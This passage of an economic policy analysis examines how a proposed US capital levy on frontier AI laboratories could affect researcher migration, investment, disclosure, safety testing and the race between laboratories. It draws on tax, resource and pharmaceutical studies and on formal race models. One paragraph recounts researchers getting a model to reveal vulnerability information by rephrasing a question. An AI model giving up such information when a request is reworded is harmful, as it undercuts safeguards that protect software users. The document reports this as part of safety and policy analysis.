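Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records from 1977 to 2000 to measure how income tax affected where the top 1% of inventors lived. When inventors could keep 1% more of their income in a country, the number of its own top inventors who lived there rose by about 0.03%, and the number of top foreign inventors rose by about 1%.

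This difference matters because American laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that only 37% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States.

Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares promised earlier. The Senate bill would roughly halve the value of the shares, cutting the researcher's pay by 35%. If the cut were permanent and the estimates applied to AI, the number of top American researchers in the United States would fall by about 1%, and the number of top foreign researchers by about a third. The estimate for foreign researchers is probably too high, because laboratories could offer more cash to those they most wanted to keep. Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors responded less to a country's taxes if their employer did much of its research there.

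Researchers move more readily within the United States. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), Moretti and Wilson studied scientists with unusually many patents. A 1% rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another increased the net flow of scientists towards it by about 1.8% in the long run. That percentage applies to the number who move each year, which is much smaller than the number who live there. A state that taxed its laboratories heavily would therefore lose its researchers gradually.

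### Moving the computers

Computers are harder to move than people. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters. A new data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs roughly $50 billion with its chips and needs a grid connection that can take years to arrange. A 5% levy on OpenAI at its June value would be about $42.5 billion, less than the cost of one such data centre. A 50% levy would be $425 billion, enough to pay for eight of them.

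This comparison overstates the obstacle for a company that rents its computers. Such a company could change its legal home and keep renting American data centres, or rent abroad as its current contracts ended. But few places have enough spare capacity for a frontier laboratory, and its competitors would want to rent the same chips.

The US government also has some control over where a laboratory could go. It requires licences to export the most advanced AI chips to many countries, including the United Arab Emirates, which has plenty of cheap energy and wants to attract AI companies. A laboratory that left to avoid an American levy might not get a licence. It could buy chips more freely in Britain or Japan, but would pay much more for electricity there.

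The need to reach customers would be a weaker reason for a laboratory to stay, because it can sell access to a model over the internet from almost anywhere. However, American government agencies might refuse to buy from a company that had left to avoid tax, and Congress could restrict its sales to everyone else.

### A company that did move

Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, shows how quickly an AI business can relocate. It released its main product in March 2025 and raised $75 million from investors led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. That summer it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, took about 40 of its main engineers there and dismissed most of its other Chinese staff. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion.

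The Chinese government did not accept that Manus had left. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began examining whether the sale broke Chinese rules on exporting technology. In March the authorities reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the country's planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal.

Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to attract American investors and customers, not to avoid a levy. Tension between the United States and China had made both hard to get from there. Manus was also much easier to move than OpenAI would be, because it built its product on other companies' models and needed no huge data centres of its own. Even so, the move did not put the company beyond the Chinese government's reach. The United States could also obstruct a departing laboratory, for example by withholding chip licences or access to its market, although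 it would be less likely than China to stop founders from leaving the country.

A frontier laboratory that feared a levy would be more likely to expand abroad than to leave all at once. It could hire its next research team in London, rent its next data centre in Norway, and keep its existing staff in San Francisco. This would look like ordinary growth. But if it concentrated its expansion in one foreign country until a quarter of its business was there, it could move its legal home there and qualify for the exception in the Senate bill.

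## Investment and disclosure when a levy is expected

A company that fears a levy can invest less, borrow more, pay its owners sooner, or disclose less about its performance, all without relocating. How strongly it responds depends on how much the fear of a levy lowers the value of its assets.

### How a yearly risk lowers value

The earlier example of a project that returned 130 involved the risk of a levy in a single year. A company that expects to last for decades faces that risk every year. The levy hazard is the probability that the government imposes a levy in a given year.

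Suppose an investment pays $10 a year forever and investors require a return of 10%. If nobody expects a levy, the investment is worth $100. Now suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a levy that would take half the investment.

If levies can recur, the owner loses an average of 2.5% of the investment each year. Investors then need 12.5% a year before levies to end up with 10%, so they will pay only $80. With D for the yearly payment, r for the required return, h for the levy hazard and t for the share taken, the formula is

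value = D / (r + ht).

If only one levy can ever happen, whatever the owner keeps is safe afterwards. The remaining half pays $5 a year and is worth $50. The value V before the levy must then satisfy

rV = D + h × ((1 − t)D/r − V).

The left side is the return investors require in a year. The right side is the yearly payment plus the expected change in value from a levy, which is negative. Solving for V gives

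V = (D/r) × (r + h(1 − t)) / (r + h),

or $83.33 in the example. The risk therefore lowers the value by 16.7% if there can be only one levy and by 20% if there can be more. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

| Yearly chance of a 50% levy | Fall in value if only one can happen | Fall in value if levies can recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 33.3% |
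| 20% | 33.3% | 50% |

At a hazard of 5%, a believable promise never to repeat the levy is worth only $3.33 to the owner before the first levy. After the levy, the promise adds $20 to the value of a new investment that pays $10 a year, which is worth $100 if investors trust the promise and $80 if they think the risk is unchanged. A company deciding whether to build a data centre the year after the levy would need a return of 10% if investors trust the promise and 12.5% if they think the risk is unchanged.

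Share prices would give a rough idea of what investors believed. If the levy arrived suddenly and investors trusted the promise, the original owners' holding would fall 40%, from $83.33 to $50. If investors thought the hazard was still 5%, it would fall 50%. If the levy convinced them that the hazard had risen from 5% to 20%, the owners' remaining half would be worth $25, a loss of 69%.

These figures assume the same payment every year, but investors in frontier AI mostly expect to be paid much later. If the hazard is 5% and levies can recur, a single payment due in two years loses about 5% of its value, one due in ten years loses 22%, and one due in twenty years loses 39%. Assets that wear out quickly lose less, so the same hazard lowers the value of a set of chips by only about 8% if the chips earn a fifth less each year than the year before. Fear of a levy should therefore discourage long-term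 research more than chip purchases.

### How companies could adjust

A company that expects a levy would have most reason to cut spending it can't recover, such as the cost of a training run. Chips would count towards the levy too, but the company could resell them and pay out the money if the levy looked close.

Borrowing also reduces what a levy can take. Suppose a company has $100 billion of assets and no debt, so a 50% levy costs its owners $50 billion. If it had borrowed $60 billion and paid that to the owners, the company would be worth $40 billion and the levy would take $20 billion. The owners would have $80 billion instead of $50 billion. But the company would go bankrupt if its assets lost more than 40% of their value, which is a serious risk for an AI laboratory. Borrowing also wouldn't protect the owners from a levy on everything they have, because that would tax the $60 billion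 as well.

The Senate bill would give companies a further reason to borrow, since it doubles the cost of issuing new shares.

A possible levy is usually a weak reason to pay out cash early. A $10 billion dividend saves shareholders $5 billion if a 50% levy follows, but if the chance of a levy is 5% a year, the expected saving over the next year is only $250 million. Rich American shareholders would owe up to $2.4 billion in income tax on that dividend, so they would gain from the early payment only if a levy seemed imminent or they would have received the money soon anyway. Google and Nvidia could afford such dividends, but OpenAI could not.

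A laboratory can also rent its computers. If it sells shares to buy a $50 billion data centre, a 50% levy takes half of that value. If it rents the same data centre, the landlord bears the risk. A landlord who also expected to owe the levy, as most would under the Senate bill, would charge more. For the chips that earn a fifth less each year, the first year's rent on $100 of equipment would have to rise from $30 to $32.50. A landlord not subject to the levy would not need the extra $2.50, so the laboratory might use as much computing power as before, with more of it in countries like Norway.

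### Evidence from oil and forests

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, started from the same idea, that the risk of losing an asset works like a higher interest rate. They counted capital levies as a form of expropriation, along with outright seizure and unexpected export taxes.

Nobody can directly observe how secure ownership is, so Bohn and Deacon estimated it from politics. They measured how investment varied with a country's type of government and with events such as revolutions and assassinations, after allowing for income, schooling and trade. Investment as a share of national output was 8.5 percentage points higher in parliamentary democracies than in monarchies, a difference of about half the average investment rate. They combined these political effects into an index of ownership security, then compared it with how countries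 used their oil and forests.

Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on the index of ownership security, a fairly typical difference, drilled 46% more wells a year. They also pumped their known reserves about 25% faster. Many economists had expected the opposite, because an owner who fears losing an oil field has a reason to empty it quickly. Bohn and Deacon attribute the result to the expensive equipment needed to produce oil, which owners won't buy if they might lose it. Clearing a forest takes little equipment, and forests did shrink faster where ownership was less secure.

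The index varies mostly between countries, which also differ in many other ways. Once Bohn and Deacon allowed for permanent differences between countries, the effect on drilling was no longer statistically significant. When they looked at oil production within each of 25 countries over time, they found a significant effect in only seven. In three of those, Iran, Iraq and Oman, producers pumped faster as the risk rose. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, also call the evidence on extraction mixed. Their model, in which firms don't know in advance which of them will lose access to the resource, could explain the mixed evidence.

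A frontier AI company resembles both industries in some ways. It can keep selling access to a model it has already trained, and fear of a levy gives it a reason to earn that money quickly. Its next model is more like an undrilled oil field, because the company has to spend billions on it before earning anything from it. The 46% figure reflects the difference between stable democracies and countries with frequent revolutions, so it is not a forecast for AI.

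### Evidence from drug research

Drug companies are a closer comparison. They spend heavily for years before they know whether a drug will work, and American drug companies have faced political threats to their profits in a country with strong courts.

In 1993 President Clinton proposed the Health Security Act, which drug companies feared would limit their prices. Congress never passed it, but *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation* (Golec, Hegde and Vernon, 2009) found that the companies whose shares fell most on news about the bill later spent less on research than expected. The paper conservatively estimated that the bill reduced research spending by about $1 billion, at a time when the industry was spending roughly $13 billion a year.

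This is the most relevant finding for Senator Sanders's bill, because it suggests that a proposal can reduce investment without becoming law. But the size of the reduction is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending* (2005), put the loss at $1.6 billion. Companies with poor prospects might also have had falling share prices and cut research for reasons unrelated to the threat of price constraints.

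In August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which lets Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some of its best-selling drugs once they have been on sale for years. Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, compared large drug companies that depended heavily on Medicare with those that depended on it less. If the law had discouraged research, the first group should have cut back on it relative to the second.

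They found no sign of this. A company at the 75th percentile of dependence on Medicare increased the share of its revenue that it spent on research by 1.1 percentage points more than one at the 25th percentile, although the difference was not statistically significant. Total research spending did increase significantly at the companies that depended more on Medicare. The law also limits what patients pay, which may increase sales and could explain the result. The data end in 2024, before any negotiated price took effect, and exclude the small companies that find it hardest to raise money.

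The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research group that drug companies fund, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026). The average number of trials of approved drugs that companies started each month fell 36.6%, from 144 before the law to 92 afterwards. But government-funded trials of such drugs also fell, by 28.3%, although NPC found no significant change from their earlier trend.

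NPC's method also makes recent years look worse than they were. It counts only trials of drugs that had won approval by March 2026. A drug that entered a trial in 2016 had about ten years to win approval, while one that entered its first trial in 2025 had at most 15 months, so the count would probably have fallen even without the law.

NPC's comparison of two kinds of cancer drug is more persuasive. Medicare can negotiate prices for small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, four years earlier than for biologics, which come from living cells. After the law passed, companies started 3.4 fewer small-molecule trials a month than the trend in biologics would predict. NPC says its findings are not causal, but one would expect this pattern if companies were avoiding the drugs most exposed to the law.

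Frank and Graham could be partly right, and so could NPC. Companies may have moved money from further trials of old drugs to the development of new ones, whose prices the law doesn't affect for years. An AI company could not avoid a levy on half its value by moving money between projects, because the levy would take half the value of every project it owned, old or new. The reassuring results from the 2022 law are therefore weaker evidence about a levy than they seem.

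### Why the effect on AI companies is hard to measure

Sanders first announced his plan on the day Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* adds that Senator Warren proposed a tax on data centres the same day. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a public share price that could show investors' reaction. Anthropic had announced a $65 billion funding round a week earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, so the round's valuation of about $965 billion can't show how investors responded to Sanders' plan.

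A much more immediate threat followed on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic said it was taking its two newest models offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) asks whether investors had fully accounted for the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight. If private investors became more cautious about Anthropic that month, the order could easily have been the reason.

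Anthropic's value at its flotation in November was far above $965 billion, so the threat of a levy did not deter most investors. It could still have lowered the share price somewhat. But a discount of 2.5%, as in the earlier example of a 5% chance of a levy, would be very hard to detect in a share price that rose by 30% between 24 and 30 November.

The prospectuses from Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, could not settle the question either, because companies list almost every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and rarely say how likely each one is. If Sanders reintroduces the bill in January, researchers could run a better test by comparing the change in Anthropic's share price that day with the changes at technology companies that would not owe the levy.

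### Reasons to hide success

If a levy applies only above some level of revenue, value or capability, a company gains by appearing to be below that level. The table shows how it might do so.

| What triggers the levy | How a company could avoid triggering it | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Delay sales, use its best model only internally, or split itself up | Lost income |
| Market value | Stay private and avoid funding rounds that set a high price | Less money from investors |
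| Capability | Run fewer tests, or give outside testers a weaker version | Customers and investors underrate the model |

Suppose an AI company would be worth $800 billion if it sold its new model openly, or $600 billion if it kept the model secret and used it only for its own research. Without a levy, it would sell the model. If publicly reaching that level of capability triggered a 50% levy, the owners would keep $400 billion by selling, so they would prefer secrecy. They would sell only if the rate were below 25%.

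This kind of secrecy would also undermine Eichengreen's contingent levy, which depends on a trigger that outsiders can verify. If the trigger is a level of model capability, the company controls much of the evidence that a model has reached it.

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies do respond this way. Durnev and Guriev (2008), in *The Resource Curse*, argue that governments are more tempted to seize profits from oil and other natural resources when prices are high, and that companies protect themselves by disclosing less. They studied 72 industries in 51 countries over 16 years. Looking at oil price changes is useful because a single company usually has little influence over the world price, so a rise makes it a more attractive target even if its managers have changed nothing.

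In a later version, *Resource Curse*, Durnev and Guriev used data on more than 16,000 companies in 84 countries. They found that companies prone to expropriation were less transparent in countries where property rights were less secure. They also argued that this secrecy slows growth, because investors who know less about companies are worse at choosing which ones to fund.

The damage should be greatest in industries that rely on outside investors. Durnev, Errunza and Molchanov, in *Property rights protection, corporate transparency, and growth*, studied 59 industries in 69 countries. Where property rights were weak, the industries with the most to gain from transparency invested less efficiently and grew more slowly than industries that could do without it. Frontier laboratories need tens of billions of dollars from outsiders, who want to know what they are funding. This would limit how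 much a laboratory could hide, but the laboratory could still show investors results privately without publishing them.

Most of these studies compare countries where property rights are secure with countries where they are not. In the United States, a listed company that hid revenue from its investors would risk prosecution for fraud, and its auditors might notice. It has much more freedom over what it reveals about a model's abilities, so it would be more likely to hide those than its revenue.

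### What this could mean for safety reporting

Safety tests often measure capability. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, testers have it attempt an attack, and success is evidence of both danger and commercial value. If such results could trigger a levy, a laboratory would have a reason to run fewer tests, describe the results vaguely, or give outside testers less time with the model.

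The June order against Anthropic shows how much a test result can hurt a company. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got one of the new models, Fable 5, to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the restrictions followed. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find them too. Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode, said the normal response would have been to tell Anthropic and let it fix the problem. Other laboratories may have concluded that they should be careful about who tests their models, and a levy would give them another reason to be.

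This problem is smaller under the Senate bill than under a levy tied to capability. OpenAI's revenue is so far above the bill's threshold that the company could not escape the levy by making its models look weaker. It also would not gain by looking less valuable, because it would pay in shares. Companies still below the threshold would still have an incentive to hide, as would any company that expected a second levy with a different trigger.

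A levy could make laboratories more open. Directors elected by the public fund would be entitled to see information that outsiders can't, and could ask for safety test results. Faivre and Cen point out that the tax system already has independent public auditing, which many newer forms of AI regulation lack, and that a tax on AI could pay for better oversight. But tax auditors are trained to check accounts, not to judge what a model can do. Directors also depend on managers for much of what they know. If managers thought the fund's directors would pass sensitive results to politicians considering another levy, they might keep those results out of board papers.

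A company that sells shares to the public must publish regular accounts, which a laboratory that feared a levy might prefer to avoid. Anthropic went public despite the Senate bill, presumably because it needed the money. Its status as a public benefit corporation may also encourage disclosure. According to Axios, the company must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. This gives its directors some legal protection if they publish a worrying test result that costs shareholders money.

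Auditing can itself harm a company. *The Dark Side of Disclosure*, a study of more than 70,000 firms in 121 countries, found that audited firms had slightly less trouble raising money but considerably more trouble with corruption, and on balance grew more slowly. Most of these firms were in developing countries, and *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* (2017) reports that the harm from openness depends on the quality of a country's institutions. American companies should therefore have less to fear from publishing their accounts, unless they expect Congress to use those accounts to decide which companies to tax next.

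Congress could reduce the incentive for secrecy by basing a levy on something that outsiders already measure. Utilities record how much electricity a data centre uses, for example, although Faivre and Cen note that the electricity used for AI is hard to separate from the rest. If the levy were based on electricity use, a laboratory could publish an alarming test result without increasing its tax bill, though electricity use is a poor guide to what a model can do.

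## Effects on safety spending and on the race between laboratories

No government has imposed a capital levy on AI companies, so nobody has observed how one affects their safety spending or how fast they build new models. The predictions below come from mathematical models of races and from comparisons with other industries. Most race models imply that a levy taking the same fraction of every company would do little to slow a race, while one that fell mainly on the winner could slow it a lot.

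### How much companies spend to win

Growiec and colleagues expect "winner-takes-most" competition in AI, because they think a company can copy its software almost instantly onto all the computers it can get. Economists study this kind of competition as a contest, in which rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. In the standard version, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys, a company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends

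V × (n − 1) / n².

If four rivals compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, each spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. If they expect a levy to take half the prize, their total spending falls to $375 billion.

This result assumes that the rivals are equally good, care only about money and don't mind risk, and that the levy gives the public fund half the prize but none of the cost of winning it. Under the Senate bill, that last assumption would hold for a company that paid for its spending by selling new shares. If the company used its profits instead, the fund would bear half the cost, and the private owners would want to spend as much as before. The bill would therefore restrain OpenAI, which has to keep raising money, more than a profitable rival.

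Some founders also want to win because they want power, or because they believe they would handle powerful AI more responsibly than their rivals. Suppose each founder values this at another $1,000 billion, which the levy doesn't reduce. Total spending would then be $1,500 billion without a levy and $1,125 billion with one, so it would fall by a quarter instead of a half. A levy paid in voting shares would also take some of the power, so it should restrain such founders more than a levy paid in cash.

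The result also changes if a foreign rival is untaxed. If one American and one foreign company compete for the $1,000 billion prize and neither expects a levy, each spends $250 billion. If only the American company expects a levy to take half its prize, it spends $111 billion and the foreign company spends $222 billion. Combined spending falls from $500 billion to $333 billion, and the American company's chance of winning falls from a half to a third.

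Whether lower spending is good depends on what the spending produces. Corchón distinguishes contests that create nothing of value, such as lobbying for a monopoly, from contests like research, which a government may want to subsidise. AI research can be both useful and dangerous. The contest model doesn't show how companies divide their money between making AI more capable and making it safer.

### The gap between winning and losing

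*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between safety and speed in a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster.

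Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the gap between winning and losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2. Losing to the leader is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. If e were 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2,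 and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

Suppose that winning would leave a company's owners with $1,000 billion and losing would leave them with $500 billion, so e is 0.5. A 50% levy on both companies reduces these amounts to $500 billion and $250 billion. Losing is still worth half as much as winning, and a disaster still leaves the owners with nothing, so the chance of disaster stays at 60%. If only the winner pays a levy, at 25%, the amounts are $750 billion and $500 billion. Then e falls from 0.5 to one third, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A 50% levy on the winner alone would make winning and losing worth the same, so neither company would have any reason to sacrifice safety.

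Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study a voluntary promise by AI companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The effect depends on how much the companies value what the money pays for. If the winner gives up a fraction t of the prize, and the companies value each dollar given away at a fraction v of a dollar kept, the gap becomes

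e × (1 − t) / (1 − t + tv).

The table applies this to the example above, with half the prize given away.

| Value to the companies of a dollar given away | Gap between winning and losing | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 60% |
| 10 cents | 0.45 | 56% |
| 60 cents | 0.31 | 36% |
| A full dollar | 0.25 | 20% |

Bova and colleagues found that, in a typical race between two companies, both would gain by promising to donate the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. They would lose the money but be much less likely to suffer a disaster.

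Owners who paid the Senate bill's levy would probably be near the top of the table. A founder who gave up billions of dollars would get back about $1,000 a year, like everyone else. The levy would reduce the gap more if the money went to something all the companies valued, such as shared safety research.

### Races in which companies can watch each other

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the last stretch of development, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Reaching the end of this stretch earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory also has a business that it keeps no matter who wins, but a catastrophe at any of them would destroy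 all three.

In Gan's main example, racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages.

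In this example, the prize makes up half of the laboratories' total value. A levy that took two-thirds of the prize and nothing from the rest of their businesses would reduce that share to a quarter, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. A levy that took two-thirds of everything would leave the share at half, so the laboratories would race just as fast.

A levy triggered by enormous success does the most to slow a race between laboratories, but it also discourages investors more than an equally likely levy triggered by something unrelated to success. Congress would have to decide whether it was more worried about too little investment in frontier AI or about laboratories moving too fast.

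Even removing the prize would not slow the laboratories to the joint pace, because each would still ignore the danger that its speed created for the others. They would take 55 months instead of 69, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. The chance also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four. A levy that led start-ups to sell themselves to larger companies might therefore slow the race, although customers would have fewer companies to choose from.

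Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a similar conclusion about proportional levies with a different argument. In their model, companies weigh the percentage by which further progress would raise profits against the added chance of a disaster that ends all profits. If another month of development would raise future profits by 3% and add a 2% chance of disaster, development is worth continuing. A 50% levy halves the profits but leaves the 3% increase unchanged, so the company makes the same decision.

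The expectation of a levy could still make a race worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, companies are less likely to restrain themselves when they discount future profits more heavily, because the long-term benefit of avoiding a disaster then counts for less. A 5% yearly chance of a 50% levy that can recur has the same effect as adding 2.5 percentage points to the discount rate. By this argument, a levy would do less harm if everyone believed it would not return.

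A levy triggered by a model's abilities would also give companies a reason to hide their latest capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because one company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a race is safer when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. With two teams, the widest possible gap between winning and losing, and capabilities of up to 0.5, their model gives a 75% chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability and 83% if everybody does. Their result differs because their teams choose a safety level only once. A trailing team that knows everyone's capability can see how much safety it must give up to win, but no team can see a rival slow down and do the same. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the later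 models are probably a better guide.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about the effects of unequal levies. Pairs of people chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The player who had advanced further at the end won a prize, but could lose it to a setback whose likelihood depended on how often they had chosen the unsafe option. Falling behind led people to take more risks. A simple game is weak evidence about how companies behave, but it suggests that a levy that put American laboratories behind untaxed foreign ones could make them less careful, even if it made them poorer.

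### Releasing a model before the levy arrives

A levy with a known date could also affect when companies release models. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, argued that owners of oil and coal who expect stricter climate policy will extract more now. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, warned that policies meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels could therefore speed up global warming.

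Whether a tax on oil leads an owner to extract it sooner or later depends on how fast the tax rises. Suppose the owner discounts the future at 5% a year. If the tax on each barrel rises by 3% a year, waiting lowers the tax in today's money, but if it rises by 8%, the owner has a reason to extract sooner. A levy on a fixed date resembles a tax that jumps from zero to its full rate overnight.

Suppose a company could release a finished model now and earn $10 billion, or spend a year making it safer and then earn $12 billion. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth $10.9 billion, so the company waits. If it must hand over half its shares at the end of the year, waiting is worth only $5.5 billion to its current owners, and they would prefer to release the model now.

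Owners gain from an early release only if the company pays out the $10 billion before the levy. If it keeps the money, the levy takes half of that too, and waiting is again slightly better. The incentive to hurry is therefore strongest at companies with profits to distribute, such as Google. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so an early release would give its owners little to protect from the levy. They also couldn't avoid the loss by selling their shares early, because buyers who knew the date would pay less.

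A laboratory could rush out a finished model but spend less on training its successor, so an early release doesn't mean that the next model will also arrive early. In Bohn and Deacon's study, oil producers with insecure ownership similarly invested less in future output by drilling fewer wells.

A levy paid in cash could have the opposite effect on releases. If announcing a new model would add $100 billion to a company's market value, announcing it just before a 5% levy's valuation date would add $5 billion to the company's tax bill. Waiting a few weeks would probably cost less. The company might use the time for more safety tests, though it might also use the model privately to speed up its own research. A company that paid in shares would save nothing by waiting, because the government would get the same fraction of the company either way.

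When nobody knows the date of a levy, its effect on a single release is small and gives a company little reason to cancel a safety test. If there is a 5% chance each year of a 50% levy, delaying a release by a month costs the owners about an extra 0.2% of the profits from it.

### What owners have to lose

A company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, in which people who could not pay for all the damage they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A levy could make this problem worse by reducing companies' assets.

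Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion could cause an accident that does $300 billion of harm, and a safety measure would reduce the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The measure would prevent $3 billion of harm on average. But the owners can lose at most their $100 billion company, so the measure is worth only $1 billion to them.

If the $100 billion company pays a levy of $50 billion in cash, its owners have only $50 billion left to lose. The safety measure is then worth $0.5 billion to them, so they would reject it at a cost of $0.7 billion, which they would have accepted before the levy. If the company pays in new shares, it is still worth $100 billion. Its private owners have half as much to lose, but they also bear only half the cost of the measure, so they would still approve it. Victims of an accident could still claim up to $100 billion. A levy in shares is therefore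 better for safety than one in cash, at least if it doesn't lead companies to borrow heavily beforehand.

A levy also reduces what owners gain by skipping safety work. Suppose a founder would make $300 million from skipping a test, and skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the founder's $20 billion stake. The expected financial loss is $200 million. The founder values the expected harm to family, reputation and the rest of the world at another $80 million. The total loss of $280 million is less than the gain, so the founder skips the test. A 50% levy halves the gain to $150 million and the financial loss to $100 million but leaves the other $80 million unchanged. The total loss is now $180 million, which exceeds the gain, so the founder runs the test.

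The result would be the reverse for a founder who mainly wanted the glory of being first, which a levy doesn't tax. Nobody knows which motive is stronger among the people who run frontier AI companies, so a levy could make them more or less cautious. Either effect is probably smaller than that of making them pay for the harm they cause.

A levy alone would not put AI companies under the pressure that drug companies face to keep their products safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that drug companies compete intensely but rarely race to cut safety. Regulators require extensive tests before a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients strongly prefer medicines with a proven record, and companies bear much of the cost when a drug fails. Most AI products face nothing comparable, and customers find it hard to judge how safe they are. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*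 (2019) warns that without such pressure, competing companies could keep cutting safety until even winning the race was barely worthwhile.

### Which work a poorer laboratory would cut

A levy that made it harder to raise money would force some laboratories to spend less. Managers might cut safety research first because it brings in little revenue, or capability research because it costs far more. There is little direct evidence on which they would choose.

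In Gan's main example, a laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. If it had to give up a quarter of its computing power, closing its entire safety programme would cover only a fifth of the cut. A large loss of funding would therefore almost certainly slow capability research or reduce service to customers, whatever happened to safety.

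Even small cuts to safety computing could raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, if every laboratory halved the share of computing power it spent on capability research, development would take 22 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%. If every laboratory instead halved its safety computing and left capability research unchanged, it would save only a tenth as much computing power as the capability cut would. It would also learn how to make AI safe about 15% more slowly, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to between 75% and 86%.

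A government could combine a levy with a minimum level of safety spending, but laboratories might respond to safer technology by moving faster. In Gan's model, when each laboratory must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, it raises the share for capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, whereas the same safety share would reduce it to 4% under a common rule on speed.

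### One fund that owns half of every rival

The Senate bill would also change who owns the competitors. If one public fund owned half of every laboratory, it would gain little when one laboratory took business from another. In the earlier example of four companies competing for $1,000 billion, the fund would receive half the prize whichever company won, and would pay half of every company's costs. If managers gave equal weight to the interests of the fund and the private owners, and paid for the contest out of profits, total spending would fall from $750 billion to $375 billion.

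A fund with full control of all the companies would want them to stop racing. This is close to Gan's common rule, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. But the fund would need to act in every company. If just one of the three laboratories slowed to the joint pace, the others would slow only slightly, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

Some industry leaders have said they would welcome a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A shared owner with half the votes could make such an agreement easier to reach.

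But the bill may forbid the fund from doing this. The U.S. Senate text bars the commission managing the fund from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. Ordering every laboratory to delay its next model would almost certainly break this rule. Requiring each of them to run the same safety tests might not, but the bill doesn't specify which actions count as coordination. Senator Bernie Sanders's office quotes him saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but the ban would prevent the fund from using its votes in the way most likely to achieve that.

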